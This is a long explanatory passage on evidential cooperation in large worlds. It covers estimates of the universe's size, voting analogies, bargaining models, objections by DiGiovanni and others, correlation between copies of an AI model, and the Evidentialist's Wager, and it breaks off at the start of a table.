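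Cooperation can also benefit agents who cannot repay those who help them. Suppose one agent is well placed to help a second agent's values, the second a third's, and the third the first's. Each does better if all three help. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that did some of the early work on ECL, published a short introduction to it, *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, under its older name, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). According to this introduction, a cooperator should help whichever values she can benefit most, and expect those best placed to help hers to do the same.

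This reasoning rules out cheating. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like the rule to be that everyone cooperates except Dennis. He would gain from this exception, but every other player has the same sort of reason to exempt herself, so if he acts on his reason, he should expect the others to act on theirs. Pretending to cooperate fails too, because nobody is watching and a player who pretends only gets evidence that the others are pretending.

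Distance even helps the argument, because we know so little about agents that far away. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who has become expert at predicting entries in Hofstadter's game tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is then almost no further evidence about theirs, so she defects. The others have heard much the same thing, and most of them defect too. We usually have similar information about the people we deal with on Earth, which is why Oesterheld applies the argument to distant agents.

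### How large is the universe?

Nothing suggests that space ends at the edge of the observable universe. How much more space there is depends partly on its curvature. A positively curved ("closed") universe curves back on itself, as the surface of a globe does, and has a finite volume. In the simplest models, a negatively curved ("open") universe is infinite, and so is a flat one. The curvature parameter Ωₖ has the opposite sign to the curvature, so it is negative for a closed universe, positive for an open one and zero for a flat one.

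The closer a closed universe is to flat, the larger it must be. Its radius of curvature is

R = d / √|Ωₖ|,

where d is the speed of light divided by the present rate of expansion, or about 14.4 billion light years. If χ is the radius of the observable universe (46.4 billion light years) divided by R, then the whole universe has

N = 2π / (2χ − sin 2χ)

times the volume of the part we can observe. With Ωₖ = −0.01, N is about 140. With Ωₖ = −0.0001, it is about 140,000.

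Cosmologists estimate the curvature of space by observing features whose true length they know, such as ripples in the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light we can see) and the matching pattern in the spacing of galaxies. Curved space makes these features look larger or smaller than they would in flat space. *How flat can you get?* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2009) concluded with 99% confidence that the universe has at least about 5 times the volume we can observe, regardless of prior assumptions about the curvature. *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2011) raised the limit to 251 times by averaging over flat, open and closed models.

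The higher figure is uncertain because it depends on modelling assumptions. Flat and open models count as infinite, so any probability assigned to them raises the limit. Vardanyan and colleagues gave flat models a probability of 46% under one starting assumption and 99% under another, and the second assumption raised the limit to 398. Without the averaging, and with dark energy free to vary, the limit fell to about 30.

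Newer data favour a larger universe. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has mapped the spacing of galaxies much more precisely than earlier surveys. In *It's All 0k*, Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025) discuss the curvature value from DESI and microwave background data combined, 0.0023 ± 0.0011, which is about two standard errors on the open side of flat. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combines DESI with microwave data from several telescopes and gives 0.0027 ± 0.0012. Three standard errors below that is −0.0009. By the formula above, a closed universe with this curvature would still have about 5,000 times the volume we can observe.

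Later analyses have not settled whether the universe is open. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) puts the curvature 2.4 standard errors from flat, or less than 2 when the microwave data are analysed another way. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), which also uses DESI data, puts it at 2. In *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) left out the microwave background and made no assumption about the form of dark energy. Their main estimates of the curvature run from 0.22 to 0.33, with errors of 0.10 to 0.15, so they too lean towards an open universe, but a nearly flat one remains quite possible. When they dropped the nearer supernovae, the preference weakened, and one of the three estimates changed sign. Data from the Planck satellite alone had earlier pointed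 to a closed universe. And if dark energy changes over time, as other evidence suggests, the DESI results fit a flat universe to within one standard error.

Better instruments may never answer the question, because Vardanyan and colleagues argue that we cannot know the geometry if the curvature is smaller than about 0.0001. All these estimates assume that space beyond the horizon is like the space we can see. *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* points out that our observable patch could be a negligible fraction of the whole or a significant one.

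A lower limit of 251 or even 5,000 patches may also not be enough for ECL. If only one patch in a thousand contained anyone who thought about such questions, 5,000 patches would contain about five such civilisations. So the argument relies on the universe being far larger than the minimum, or on other universes existing. Oesterheld mentions several theories that imply other universes. One is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in a few informal polls. Another is eternal inflation, in which the rapid expansion that preceded our part of the universe continues elsewhere and keeps producing new universes.

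Some of these possibilities are linked. Chen and Zaldarriaga point out that negative curvature of the size hinted at in DESI data, if confirmed, would rule out one form of eternal inflation, called slow-roll, but would fit theories in which our universe formed as a bubble inside a larger one. The same measurement could therefore support an infinite space and count against one source of other universes. Even so, premise 1 is probably the least controversial of the five. An infinite world would raise a separate problem about how to add up values at all.

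### A million balls

Most distant agents will be nothing like exact copies of us, so our choice will tell us very little about any one of them. Oesterheld thinks this matters less than it seems, because there are so many of them. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. That number stays the same even if 99.99% of all agents are unaffected.

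Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number can look like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Oesterheld answers with the example of a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many that are. The expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 32, so a total below 900 would be very unlikely. Unlike the mugger's victim, someone who is owed a dollar for each blue ball will almost certainly get about $1,000.

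The word "independently" is essential. Suppose instead that the maker of the box rolled a thousand-sided die once and painted every ball blue if it came up 1, and none otherwise. Each ball still has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, and the expected number is still 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance that the box contains no blue balls. ECL could be like either box. If our uncertainty is about the details of each stranger's mind, the first box is the better model. If it is about whether reasoning can link agents from different planets, the second is better, because the answer is the same for every stranger. Under EDT the two boxes have the same expected value, but only the first removes the worry about long shots.

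Weak links might also cancel out if some agents tended to do the opposite of what we do, but Oesterheld shows that this can't happen on a large scale to a typical agent. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the variance of each of n agents' choices is at most 1/4. The variance of their total equals the sum of the separate variances plus n(n − 1) times the average covariance between two agents. Since this variance can't be negative, the average covariance must be at least −1/(4(n − 1)). An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore sum to at least −1/4, however large n is, but they can sum to as much as (n − 1)/4. So unless we are unusual, our links to other agents can have a much larger positive total than negative total.

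### When cooperation pays

A large total is not enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because the reformer's choice is also evidence about what agents who share her values will do. If she stops relieving misery to promote art, many other reformers probably do the same, which is a loss by her own standards.

Suppose that each cooperator gives up c units of her own values and adds b units to another's. Let S be the number of like-valued agents moved by the reformer's choice, meaning how many more of them she should expect to cooperate if she cooperates than if she doesn't. Let O be the same number for agents with other values, and suppose for simplicity that their help goes to hers. If she cooperates, her values lose c through her own act and c through each of the S like-valued agents, and they gain b through each of the O others. Under EDT, cooperation pays when

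O × b > (1 + S) × c.

If the only other agent has different values, S is zero and O is the evidential influence on her, so the condition is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma between two similar players.

To see what the size of the world does, let b be 3 and c be 1. Start with 10 like-valued agents, on each of whom the reformer's choice has an evidential influence of 20 percentage points, and 90 others, on each of whom it has an influence of 1 point. Then enlarge the world without changing the proportions:

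| World | Like-valued agents moved | Others moved | Gain to her values | Loss to her values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 other agents | 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 1,000 times larger | 2,000 | 900 | 2,700 | 2,001 |
| 1,000,000 times larger | 2,000,000 | 900,000 | 2,700,000 | 2,000,001 |

The first enlargement makes cooperation worthwhile because the reformer's own sacrifice, the 1 in the formula, becomes negligible. The second increases the gains and losses but does not change which act is better. If her influence on agents with other values is halved, to half a point each, the gains fall to 1.35, 1,350 and 1,350,000, and cooperation is the worse choice in a world of any size.

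In a large world, then, the condition is close to b/c > S/O. Halving every influence doesn't change this, since S and O shrink together. In the original example, helping the stranger meant a loss of 1 for the reformer and a gain of 100 for others, so she should cooperate unless her choice influences more than 100 times as many like-valued agents as others. But exact and near copies of her mostly share her values, so her strongest links count against cooperating. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may well correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

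### Treutlein's model

Treutlein's 2023 paper puts the argument into the language of game theory. There are n players in separate universes. Each has a type, which consists of her values and her circumstances, and she knows her own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. If p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t gives to another player's being of type t′, then her expected utility is

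EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t, and the sum runs over all types, including her own. The formula assumes that contributions from different universes simply add up. They would for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, but not for someone who wants a theorem to have a proof somewhere and sees no value in a second one.

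When n is large, the first term hardly matters, and n − 1 multiplies everything else, so the size of the world again doesn't affect whether a compromise is worthwhile. A compromise benefits a type if its gains from other types exceed its losses through players of its own type, with each weighted by the probability of the type involved. Treutlein notes that these probabilities can also account for any doubt about whether other players are similar enough to cooperate.

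He also examines how quickly the gains shrink as the other type becomes less likely. Take two types in symmetrical positions, each with one unit of resources per universe, and suppose that the benefit to a set of values is the square root of the resources devoted to it. Let q be the probability that another player belongs to the other type. The best symmetrical deal is for everyone to give the other type a share q² / (q² + (1 − q)²) of her resources, with these results:

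| Probability of the other type | Share given to the other type | Gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain is roughly proportional to the square of q, because a rarer partner provides less help and also has a weaker claim to be helped. If benefits grow with the logarithm of resources instead, so that the first small contribution does a lot of good, the gain falls more slowly as q shrinks. The case for cooperation is therefore much stronger when a small amount of resources can partly satisfy the strangers' values.

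### Which compromise?

So far, "cooperate" has meant one specific act. Real agents have many options and unequal resources, so even those willing to compromise may disagree about how. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who can send each other cake by post but can't communicate. The first has one vanilla cake and one strawberry, and likes vanilla twice as much. The second has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavors equally. All three would be better off if the first ended up with two vanilla cakes and one strawberry, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But many other divisions would also make them all better off, and no player can know which one the others have in mind.

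Oesterheld's solution is for everyone to maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. The weights are difficult to choose. The second player's tastes fit a scale on which strawberry is worth 4 and vanilla 1 just as well as one on which they are worth 400 and 100, but the larger scale would give her a hundred times the influence in an unweighted sum. Oesterheld favours rescaling everyone's utilities so that they vary by the same amount.

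Treutlein agrees that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum to avoid missing available improvements. But he objects that rescaling can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no deal, so they would have no reason to join. He prefers John Nash's bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the players' gains. Each player's gain is her utility under the deal minus her utility at the "disagreement point", the outcome if there is no deal. Multiplying one player's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same deal is still chosen.

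Treutlein then asks whether agents who treat their choices as evidence could settle on such a deal. He uses Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about how the players' acts are correlated, under which each player's act is best given what it indicates about the others' acts. The Nash solution meets this condition if the disagreement point is the outcome in which each type serves only its own values, but so does every other deal that improves on that outcome for everyone. Cooperation can therefore be consistent with evidential reasoning, but the result gives strangers little basis for expecting one deal over another.

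The disagreement point is also hard to define in this model, because nobody in ECL negotiates and it is unclear what would count as negotiations breaking down. The players might each serve their own values, or they might choose threats to improve their bargaining position. Treutlein shows that a deal based on threats can be worse for someone than no cooperation at all. Another problem is that two types may do better by making a deal between themselves, which may harm a third. If outsiders respond by serving their own values, there are cases in which no deal among all the types is safe from such a breakaway. A safe deal always exists if a group that breaks away expects the worst that outsiders could do while still efficiently pursuing their own values, but distant strangers would have to share this expectation without discussing it.

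The practical requirements of a compromise are therefore vague. Oesterheld recommends encouraging cooperation, moral reflection and tolerance of many values, and making sure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory. Treutlein notes that campaigning for one's own values might become pointless, since it would be evidence that others are campaigning for theirs. Much of this advice would also appeal to people unfamiliar with ECL.

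### Cooperation without a trading partner

People often confuse ECL with *acausal trade*, in which two agents who can't communicate reach a bargain by modelling each other. For example, each might know the other's source code and cooperate if and only if the other does. This risks being circular, because the first agent has to predict the second, who is predicting the first. Oesterheld cites work from 2014 showing that two programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this problem and cooperate. Humans can't inspect an unknown alien's mind, so acausal trade mostly comes up in discussions of superintelligent AI.

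ECL doesn't require such a model. According to CLR, the agent's own decision already serves as her prediction of what similar reasoners will do. People can therefore use ECL now, but it depends on the strong assumption that her decision is evidence of what agents with different goals will do, not only near copies of her.

It is disputed whether this is a difference in kind. Oesterheld says that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents know enough about their similarity to skip the modelling. A commenter on *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, a set of questions and answers on LessWrong, would instead call acausal trade a special case of superrationality. The commenter also doubts that ECL avoids the circle. Suppose that you and a stranger used to think alike, but you have now started reasoning about ECL and the stranger hasn't.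 Your new reasoning may have broken the link you meant to rely on. To be confident that it hasn't, you have to consider whether the stranger is reasoning the same way about you, which looks much like modelling a trading partner.

One contributor to the answers said they were confused about how the two ideas are related, but suggested some practical differences. A trader wants to learn as much as possible about her partner and check that the partner is keeping to the bargain. In ECL, learning what the other agent does destroys the evidence that one's own choice would have provided. ECL also doesn't, in principle, need another agent. If raising your hand were evidence that a distant rock would fall, you could take that into account, but you couldn't bargain with the rock. These examples separate the two definitions but are less help with the reader's objection, because the strangers who matter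 to ECL are reasoners, and a link with them has to survive reasoning about the link.

CLR still lists research on ECL, including work from 2025, but its *Overview* states that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities".

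## How much one choice reveals about distant strangers

The reformer can't find out how similar the art lover's reasoning is to her own, so she has to estimate the link between them from more familiar cases. A national election is a useful case because millions of people who are alike in some ways and different in others face the same choice, and most make it without consulting one another.

### Getting out of bed to vote

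A single vote hardly ever decides a large election. Leslie imagines being a Democrat whose party looks sure to win, and asks why he should bother to vote. Suppose that the universe is deterministic and that all other Democrats are exactly like him in everything that affects whether they vote. If he votes, they all vote. If he stays in bed, he causes the loss of only one vote but ensures the loss of tens of millions. Real Democrats are only somewhat alike, so his vote may ensure only a slight tendency to vote in each of them. But across several million people, that tendency can still produce a hundred or more votes. For example, if five million people are each 0.002 percentage points more likely to vote, the expected gain is 100 votes.

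Leslie admits that this has a disappointing side. Some Republicans are as fond of their beds as he is, and his getting up is evidence that they get up too. If D is the number of his fellow supporters and d is his evidential influence on each one's voting, and R and r are the same figures for his opponents, his party's margin should grow by

1 + D × d − R × r.

Suppose Leslie votes Democratic in an election with five million potential voters on each side, and his voting makes each Democrat 0.002 percentage points more likely to vote and each Republican 0.0016 points more likely. His vote would then be accompanied by about 180 others, 100 for his side and 80 against, so the margin would improve by only 21, including his own vote. Leslie still expects a gain because he expects Democrats to resemble him more than Republicans do.

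The argument for cooperating with distant strangers depends on evidential links with people who want something different, although such links are a disadvantage in an election. *Implications of Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Finnveden, 2023) considers rival factions whose supporters can spend their resources on fighting each other or on a public good. A supporter who spends less on fighting has evidence that other people do the same, perhaps on both sides. How much less she should spend depends on the ratio between her evidence about her own faction and her evidence about the other one, since her side loses ground if only her allies do the same.

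### One vote and a thousand polled voters

In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, Fullhart (2024) makes a fuller case for voting under EDT. He imagines a voter in New Jersey, where forecasters give her candidate 56 to 64% of the vote and a better than 99% chance of winning the state. Under CDT, she should stay at home. One vote in a close state may have a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, on an optimistic estimate by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan. But under EDT, the New Jersey voter can also count her vote as evidence about similar people in the close states.

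Fullhart supports this with evidence that members of the same demographic groups tend to vote alike. He also cites research finding that people who behave a certain way think that behaviour is more common than others do, and that their estimates tend to become more accurate when they are first asked how they would respond themselves. So a person's own response seems to be some evidence of how others would respond.

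The demographic evidence is weaker than it looks. A voter who knows that she is a graduate living in a city already knows how such people tend to vote. Like the smoker who has noticed her craving, she should count only what her choice adds to this knowledge.

A simple model shows how much it could add. Suppose a woman regards herself as a random member of a group, knows nothing about the group's turnout, and thinks every turnout rate equally likely. She should then expect two-thirds of the group to vote if she votes and one-third if she doesn't. Now suppose she has also seen what k other random members will do. Her influence on each remaining member becomes

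1 / (k + 3).

With no poll, this is a third, as before. After a reliable poll of 1,000 people, it is about a tenth of a percentage point, or about 5,000 votes in a group of five million. The figure would fall to about four votes only if she knew what a million of them were going to do. If her choice were evidence of a net 1,000 extra votes in a close state, the chance that those votes changed the result would be roughly 1,000 times the chance for a single vote, or one in 10,000.

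This helps Fullhart answer the objection that a voter learns so much from polls and past results that her own choice gives her no further evidence. He also replies that the result in the close states remains uncertain despite the polls, and that polls may show that other voters are weighing the same considerations as she is, which would strengthen the link between her choice and theirs.

Fullhart is less troubled than Leslie by the opposing voters. A promise of higher taxes on the rich might bring out both sides, but he finds it hard to believe that whatever draws one candidate's supporters to the polls draws exactly as many of the rival's. That seems right, though political polarisation could bring the numbers closer together, and he says the overall effect is hard to tell. He also accepts the odd result that, under EDT, an undecided voter who has found that she always votes for the loser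 should vote for the worse candidate. He notes that when a minority has its own reasons for supporting someone, a member's vote gives little evidence about anyone outside the minority.

### Voting for an unusual reason

In the model, the voter is a random member of her group. A woman who votes because she has read Leslie doesn't fit that description, since most of her fellow supporters have never thought about quasi-causation and vote for other reasons. Her vote is therefore evidence about other people who have reasoned as she has. The same would be true if she abstained, because she would have weighed an argument that most supporters have never considered.

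Suppose that 500 of the five million think about voting in this way, and that her choice to vote raises the probability that each of them votes by 20 percentage points but doesn't change it for the rest. She should then expect 100 extra votes instead of 5,000. Before she began to reason about correlations, she may have been able to infer a good deal about the other 4,999,500 from her habits, but she could not use that link deliberately, because once she tried to, she would no longer be acting from habit.

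The defender answers that the people who do reason this way remain linked to her. There may also be more of them than Leslie's readership suggests. Leslie thinks the basic idea is already present in the familiar question "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?", which gets people to vote even if they know no decision theory.

Under ECL, the reformer can therefore cooperate only with agents who take evidential reasoning seriously or use some rougher version of it. A large enough world could still contain a vast number of them, but she can't count on the many agents who are kind or unkind for quite different reasons.

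In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) suggest that even decision-makers who reason about correlations may fall into clusters, with links inside each cluster and none between them. They also point out that a distant superintelligence might already know everything about us. Its own choice would then give it no evidence about our choices, because it would already know them.

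A link between two agents' choices may run in only one direction, because each agent has her own information and so her own probabilities. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence for her about Bob's, Bob's is evidence for him about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence for him about Alice's. Nguyen and Aldred think Alice should then help Charlie. If all three follow the same pattern, Charlie helps Bob and Bob helps Alice, so Alice's choice is evidence about the agent who will help her. Finnveden notes in *Asymmetric ECL* that designing such an arrangement requires estimating how much influence the other agents think *they* have. That is hard to estimate without knowing whether those agents exist.

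### Guards in an old war

No one can now help a prisoner who suffered in the First World War. But someone who accepts the argument about the whiteboard twins may wonder whether her being kind today could be evidence that some prison guards in that war were kind. Perhaps she and a guard follow vaguely similar procedures when deciding how to treat someone in their power.

One way to resist this is to treat CDT as physicists treat Newton's mechanics, which works well within certain limits. On this view, CDT holds wherever other agents can't predict the chooser. The whiteboard twins fall outside those limits because each can predict the other perfectly given its own choice. But someone had to build the twins, and situations that nobody has specially arranged should normally fall within the limits. Whether a particular case does is a question of history and physics, not decision theory.

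The war would then be a case where CDT holds. The guards were not reasoning about correlated choices, partly because most of decision theory came later. Even if a few had been, nobody at the time had the technology to build a deterministic twin. The same view implies, more tentatively, that CDT holds across the multiverse. Processes such as quantum branching and inflation may connect its parts, but they are probably too noisy to keep the decisions of distant minds correlated. Future cosmology could show otherwise. CDT might also fail in everyday life, if advertisers with far more information and computing power than their customers can predict them well enough.

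Defenders of acausal influence can accept nearly all of this. They care whether it *ever* makes sense to let the probability of a past event vary with the act one is considering. If it does, that is surprising, even if the guards are not an example. We would have to give up the general principle that trying to control the past is useless, and the principle that one should do whatever a friend who can see into the boxes would advise. It would then matter little whether we call CDT wrong or merely limited. In everyday life, defenders can still prefer to avoid acts that look silly by normal standards.

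The two sides also disagree about the word "control". Critics find it misleading to say that we can control past events and then explain that we can't influence them causally. Defenders keep the word because a twin that wants a lighthouse on the other whiteboard can, for practical purposes, get one. Critics reply that we can't do even this with the actual past.

But prediction is too coarse a test, because it comes in degrees. With Lewis's payoffs, a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. People can also act alike without any theory. Leslie describes colonels who, without contact with one another, all refuse a disgusting order because the same minimum of decency has survived their training. A guard in 1916 and a woman today might share that decency, so the guards' ignorance of decision theory isn't decisive.

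The critics still seem right about the guards, for a reason like the one in Price's doughnut example. If the woman is kind because she is decent, her kindness may be slight evidence about decent people in general, but she probably already knew roughly how decent she was. If she is kind *so that* the guards will have been kind, she is acting for a reason that no guard had.

### Mostly linked to one's own side?

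DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AI systems do, and thinks it probably shouldn't change what advanced superintelligences do either. One of his reasons is a suspicion that agents are mostly linked to others who share their values.

An agent's decisions should be most closely linked to those of others who already want what she wants. Two agents may think alike because they have a common origin, such as shared genes or a similar upbringing, or because they arrived at the same way of thinking independently. Animals that look and behave almost identically are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes converge. Similarly, Alice's decisions after lunch are more closely linked to her decisions before lunch than to those of a randomly chosen alien who also believes in evidential decision theory (EDT). The origins that lead two agents to reason alike probably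 also influence what they care about.

Sharing a decision theory may be far from enough to link two agents' choices. They must also have seen similar evidence about whether they are linked, and draw similar conclusions from it. Even the same person can respond differently to an argument depending on her mood and on who presents it, so we should not expect a strong link between a person and an alien.

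Oesterheld disagrees because he thinks a decision theory can serve any goal. Independent thinkers do converge on some things, such as arithmetic. The dispute is partly about whether choosing to cooperate is more like doing a sum, where the answer does not depend on who does it, or more like forming a political opinion. An alien might well find the same theorems about cooperation as we do but differ from us over whether to trust them and when to apply them.

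Suppose DiGiovanni is right, and the reformer's choice has 1,000 times as much influence on each agent who shares the reformer's values as on each agent who doesn't. The condition for gain depends on the total influence on each group. If the two groups are the same size, cooperation is worthwhile only if the benefit of the help is more than 1,000 times the helper's sacrifice. If the agents with different values are 1,000 times as numerous, the totals are equal, and the benefit only has to be slightly greater than the sacrifice. Stronger influence on agents with the same values therefore refutes the case for compromise only if it also outweighs the greater number of strangers with different values. Nobody knows how many such strangers there are.

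But even when an agent benefits from compromise, the gain may be very small. We can estimate it by reusing Treutlein's model with two types and square-root benefits, letting the probability of the other type stand for the share of an agent's influence that falls on agents with other values. If that share is 1%, the agent should give them about 0.01% of her resources, and she gains about 0.005%. An agent could accept every premise of ECL and still sensibly decide that the gain was not worth the time spent thinking about it.

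The reformer also needs to know what is valued by the strangers whose choices are linked to hers. If those links depend on a common origin, these strangers are not a random sample of everyone who cooperates. If she studies what evolved minds in general tend to value and devotes resources to that, she might mostly benefit agents whose choices have nothing to do with hers.

### One commitment for everyone

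One worry is that distant agents face very different choices. An act like funding a stranger's art school, for example, may have no counterpart in another civilisation. Nguyen and Aldred therefore suggest that an agent make a single, very general commitment to do her best, from now on, for the combined values of the agents she is cooperating with. They are optimistic that this commitment would occur naturally to many agents, that agents can actually make it, and that all of them are in a fairly similar position when they decide whether to. If so, it doesn't matter that their concrete options differ.

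The proposal would also weaken DiGiovanni's objection. The commitment doesn't mention the agent's own values, so her decision to make it could be about as much evidence of what strangers will decide as of what allies will. In the earlier example of 10 like-valued agents and 90 others, if she has the same influence on each of them, her total influence on the others is nine times her total influence on the like-valued agents. In a large world, any help worth more than a ninth of what the helper gives up then meets the condition for gain.

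DiGiovanni replied in the comments that the claim counts in favour of ECL and that a great deal depends on it, but he was not convinced. He argued that intending to do something is different from getting one's future self to do it. Suppose he commits today, and next year he finds that giving up a project he cares about would do much more for other agents' values than for his own. He must then decide again. Giving up the project would be evidence about others in the same concrete situation next year, but he doubts it would be evidence about what people in his present situation commit to, because by then he will know how he came to make the choice.

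Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a similar difficulty, and Spohn answered that a person who firmly decides to do something will go on to do it. If that is true of some agents, Nguyen and Aldred's proposal could work for them. A person who knows that her resolutions usually lapse has weaker evidence that anyone else's will last.

DiGiovanni considers a cruder method, changing what his future self wants, for example by spending time among people with different values. He would be wary of doing something irreversible because of such a complicated argument, especially as he might later decide it was mistaken. An ideal agent could arrange for its old values to return in that case, but he can't. The commitment also has to be abstract for many distant agents to share it, but a human can carry it out only through specific steps, and the more specific the steps, the fewer distant agents are choosing anything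 like them. DiGiovanni later wrote on LessWrong that his case against ECL ["basically holds up"](his profile there), though he did not consider it especially important.

### Predictions that nobody can check

All these estimates concern what a stranger would do given each of the agent's possible choices. She makes only one choice, so she can never check her beliefs about the others against experience. This raises a deeper worry that there may be no correct answer for different agents to converge on.

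Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code but can't fully simulate it. Each has learned rules of thumb for guessing what code will do. Alice considers promising to cooperate with anyone who makes the same promise. Her rules suggest that Bob would react badly, so she makes no promise. Bob's rules suggest that he would have promised in return. Both defect, and neither program's predictions turn out false, because Alice never made the promise that would have tested hers.

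Alice and Bob would each correct their mistakes about what programs actually do as they saw the results. But they could become equally good at predicting programs and still disagree about promises that nobody makes. Discussion may not help, since each has to interpret the other's messages using the same rules of thumb. Alice could test her beliefs by occasionally making a promise at random, but this has drawbacks and might disrupt cooperation that was already working.

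jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues for a stronger conclusion about functional decision theory. She thinks that asking what would be true if a program gave an output it doesn't in fact give is not a well-posed question, so the theory can't be made precise. She explicitly leaves evidential versions aside. An evidentialist needs only degrees of belief, which she can have before she knows what the program does. But that makes it harder for her to say that someone with different degrees of belief has made a mistake.

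The worry is less serious where people can observe many similar pairs. Someone who has watched thousands of sisters play the prisoner's dilemma has a good basis for estimating how much Ruth's choice reveals about Helen's. But nobody can observe a pair of civilisations outside each other's causal reach. The reformer may put her influence on the art lover at five percentage points while the art lover puts her own influence on the reformer at zero, and neither can correct her estimate from experience. If the art lover follows EDT, her estimate of zero will lead her to keep to her own cause. The reformer should allow for this possibility, which lowers her own estimate.

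### Copies of an AI model

Instances of one AI model are the closest real equivalent to the whiteboard twins. They run the same trained network, but they usually receive different inputs, and their answers often involve some randomness. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) shows how much a small difference in input can matter. A thousand identical deterministic agents can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. With the same inputs, either all of them volunteer or none do, so none should. If each agent sees its own serial number, number 1 can volunteer alone. But a plan in which number 2 volunteers is just as good, so the agents still need a way to settle on the same plan.

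How often instances agree does not by itself measure the influence between them. Suppose a model cooperates in 90% of runs, and the runs differ only by chance. Two instances will make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But an instance that knows the 90% figure learns nothing about the others from its own choice, so its evidential influence on them is zero. If it knows only that the figure is either 90% or 10%, and thinks these equally likely, its influence is 64 percentage points, the same as Ruth's on Helen. Finnveden's essays are mostly about AI systems that other civilisations may have built, with goals their makers never intended. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, he tentatively concludes that including these systems as partners, alongside aliens who evolved, makes little difference to how much we should care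 about distant civilisations.

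## Acting on influence over regions no one can observe

Someone who pays for malaria nets can later visit the village and count them, but the reformer has no comparable way to check the result. Everything the reformer will ever see is the same whether or not the art lover relieves the misery around her. A critic may conclude that nobody should act on such an untestable claim.

This seems too strong, because ordinary causal acts can also have results that nobody here can check. Suppose engineers launch a crewed ship today, at nearly the speed of light, towards a galaxy near the edge of the region we can affect. It will arrive so late that no message from there can ever reach us. The engineers still have good reason to pack enough food, because the crew would starve without it even out of contact. They know that people need food from those they have observed, and they assume that the same holds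 in the distant galaxy.

The reformer also has to reason from what she can observe, such as measurements of the curvature of space and how often people with different values make the same choice when they reason independently. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that evidentialists will pay for information about whether their correlations are high enough to make a deal worthwhile, provided that it is cheap and could change their minds. Suppose helping loses the reformer 1 unit of value, the art lover's help gains her 100, and her evidential influence is equally likely to be 3 percentage points or zero. Helping is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 on average. If a study could tell her which figure was right, she would help only if it was 3 points, for an average of 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, so the study is worth up to 0.5 to her.

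But we have weaker grounds for extrapolating from human minds to alien ones than from observable space to the space beyond it. Cosmologists extrapolate from space that looks much the same in every direction. Nearly all the reasoners we have studied are human, and when two of them agree, their shared ancestry and schooling may explain it. A linguist who knew only French, Spanish and Italian could measure precisely how much vocabulary they share, but would badly overestimate how much of it appears in Japanese. Similarly, studying more people makes the estimate for people more precise, but we learn little from it about a mind with a separate origin. Better evidence would come from minds with separate histories that reached the same decision. Agreement among people is still some evidence about how aliens decide, but it is weakest for the cases ECL most depends on.

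### The Evidentialist's Wager

The reformer may also doubt EDT itself. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. (Oesterheld and Treutlein are among the co-authors.)

The main example is a Newcomb problem with medicine instead of money. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Under EDT, one-boxing saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and two-boxing saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing saves exactly one more life than one-boxing.

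An agent who is unsure which theory is right can weight each theory's verdict by her credence in it. With V for evidential and U for causal expected utility, the "meta expected value" of an act A is

M(A) = P(EDT) × V(A) + P(CDT) × U(A).

Suppose she gives EDT a credence of 5%. One-boxing then gains 0.05 × 8.8 = 0.44 from EDT and loses 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from CDT, so she should take both boxes. Suppose also that other agents face similar boxes, and her one-boxing makes each of them one percentage point more likely to one-box. Under EDT, each of them adds 0.01 × 8.8 lives to the advantage of one-boxing. Under CDT they add nothing, because she doesn't affect them. With 116 such agents, the advantage under EDT is 8.8 × 2.16, or about 19 lives, and 5% of that is just over 0.95, so she should take only one box.

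| Credence in EDT | Other agents needed, at one percentage point each |
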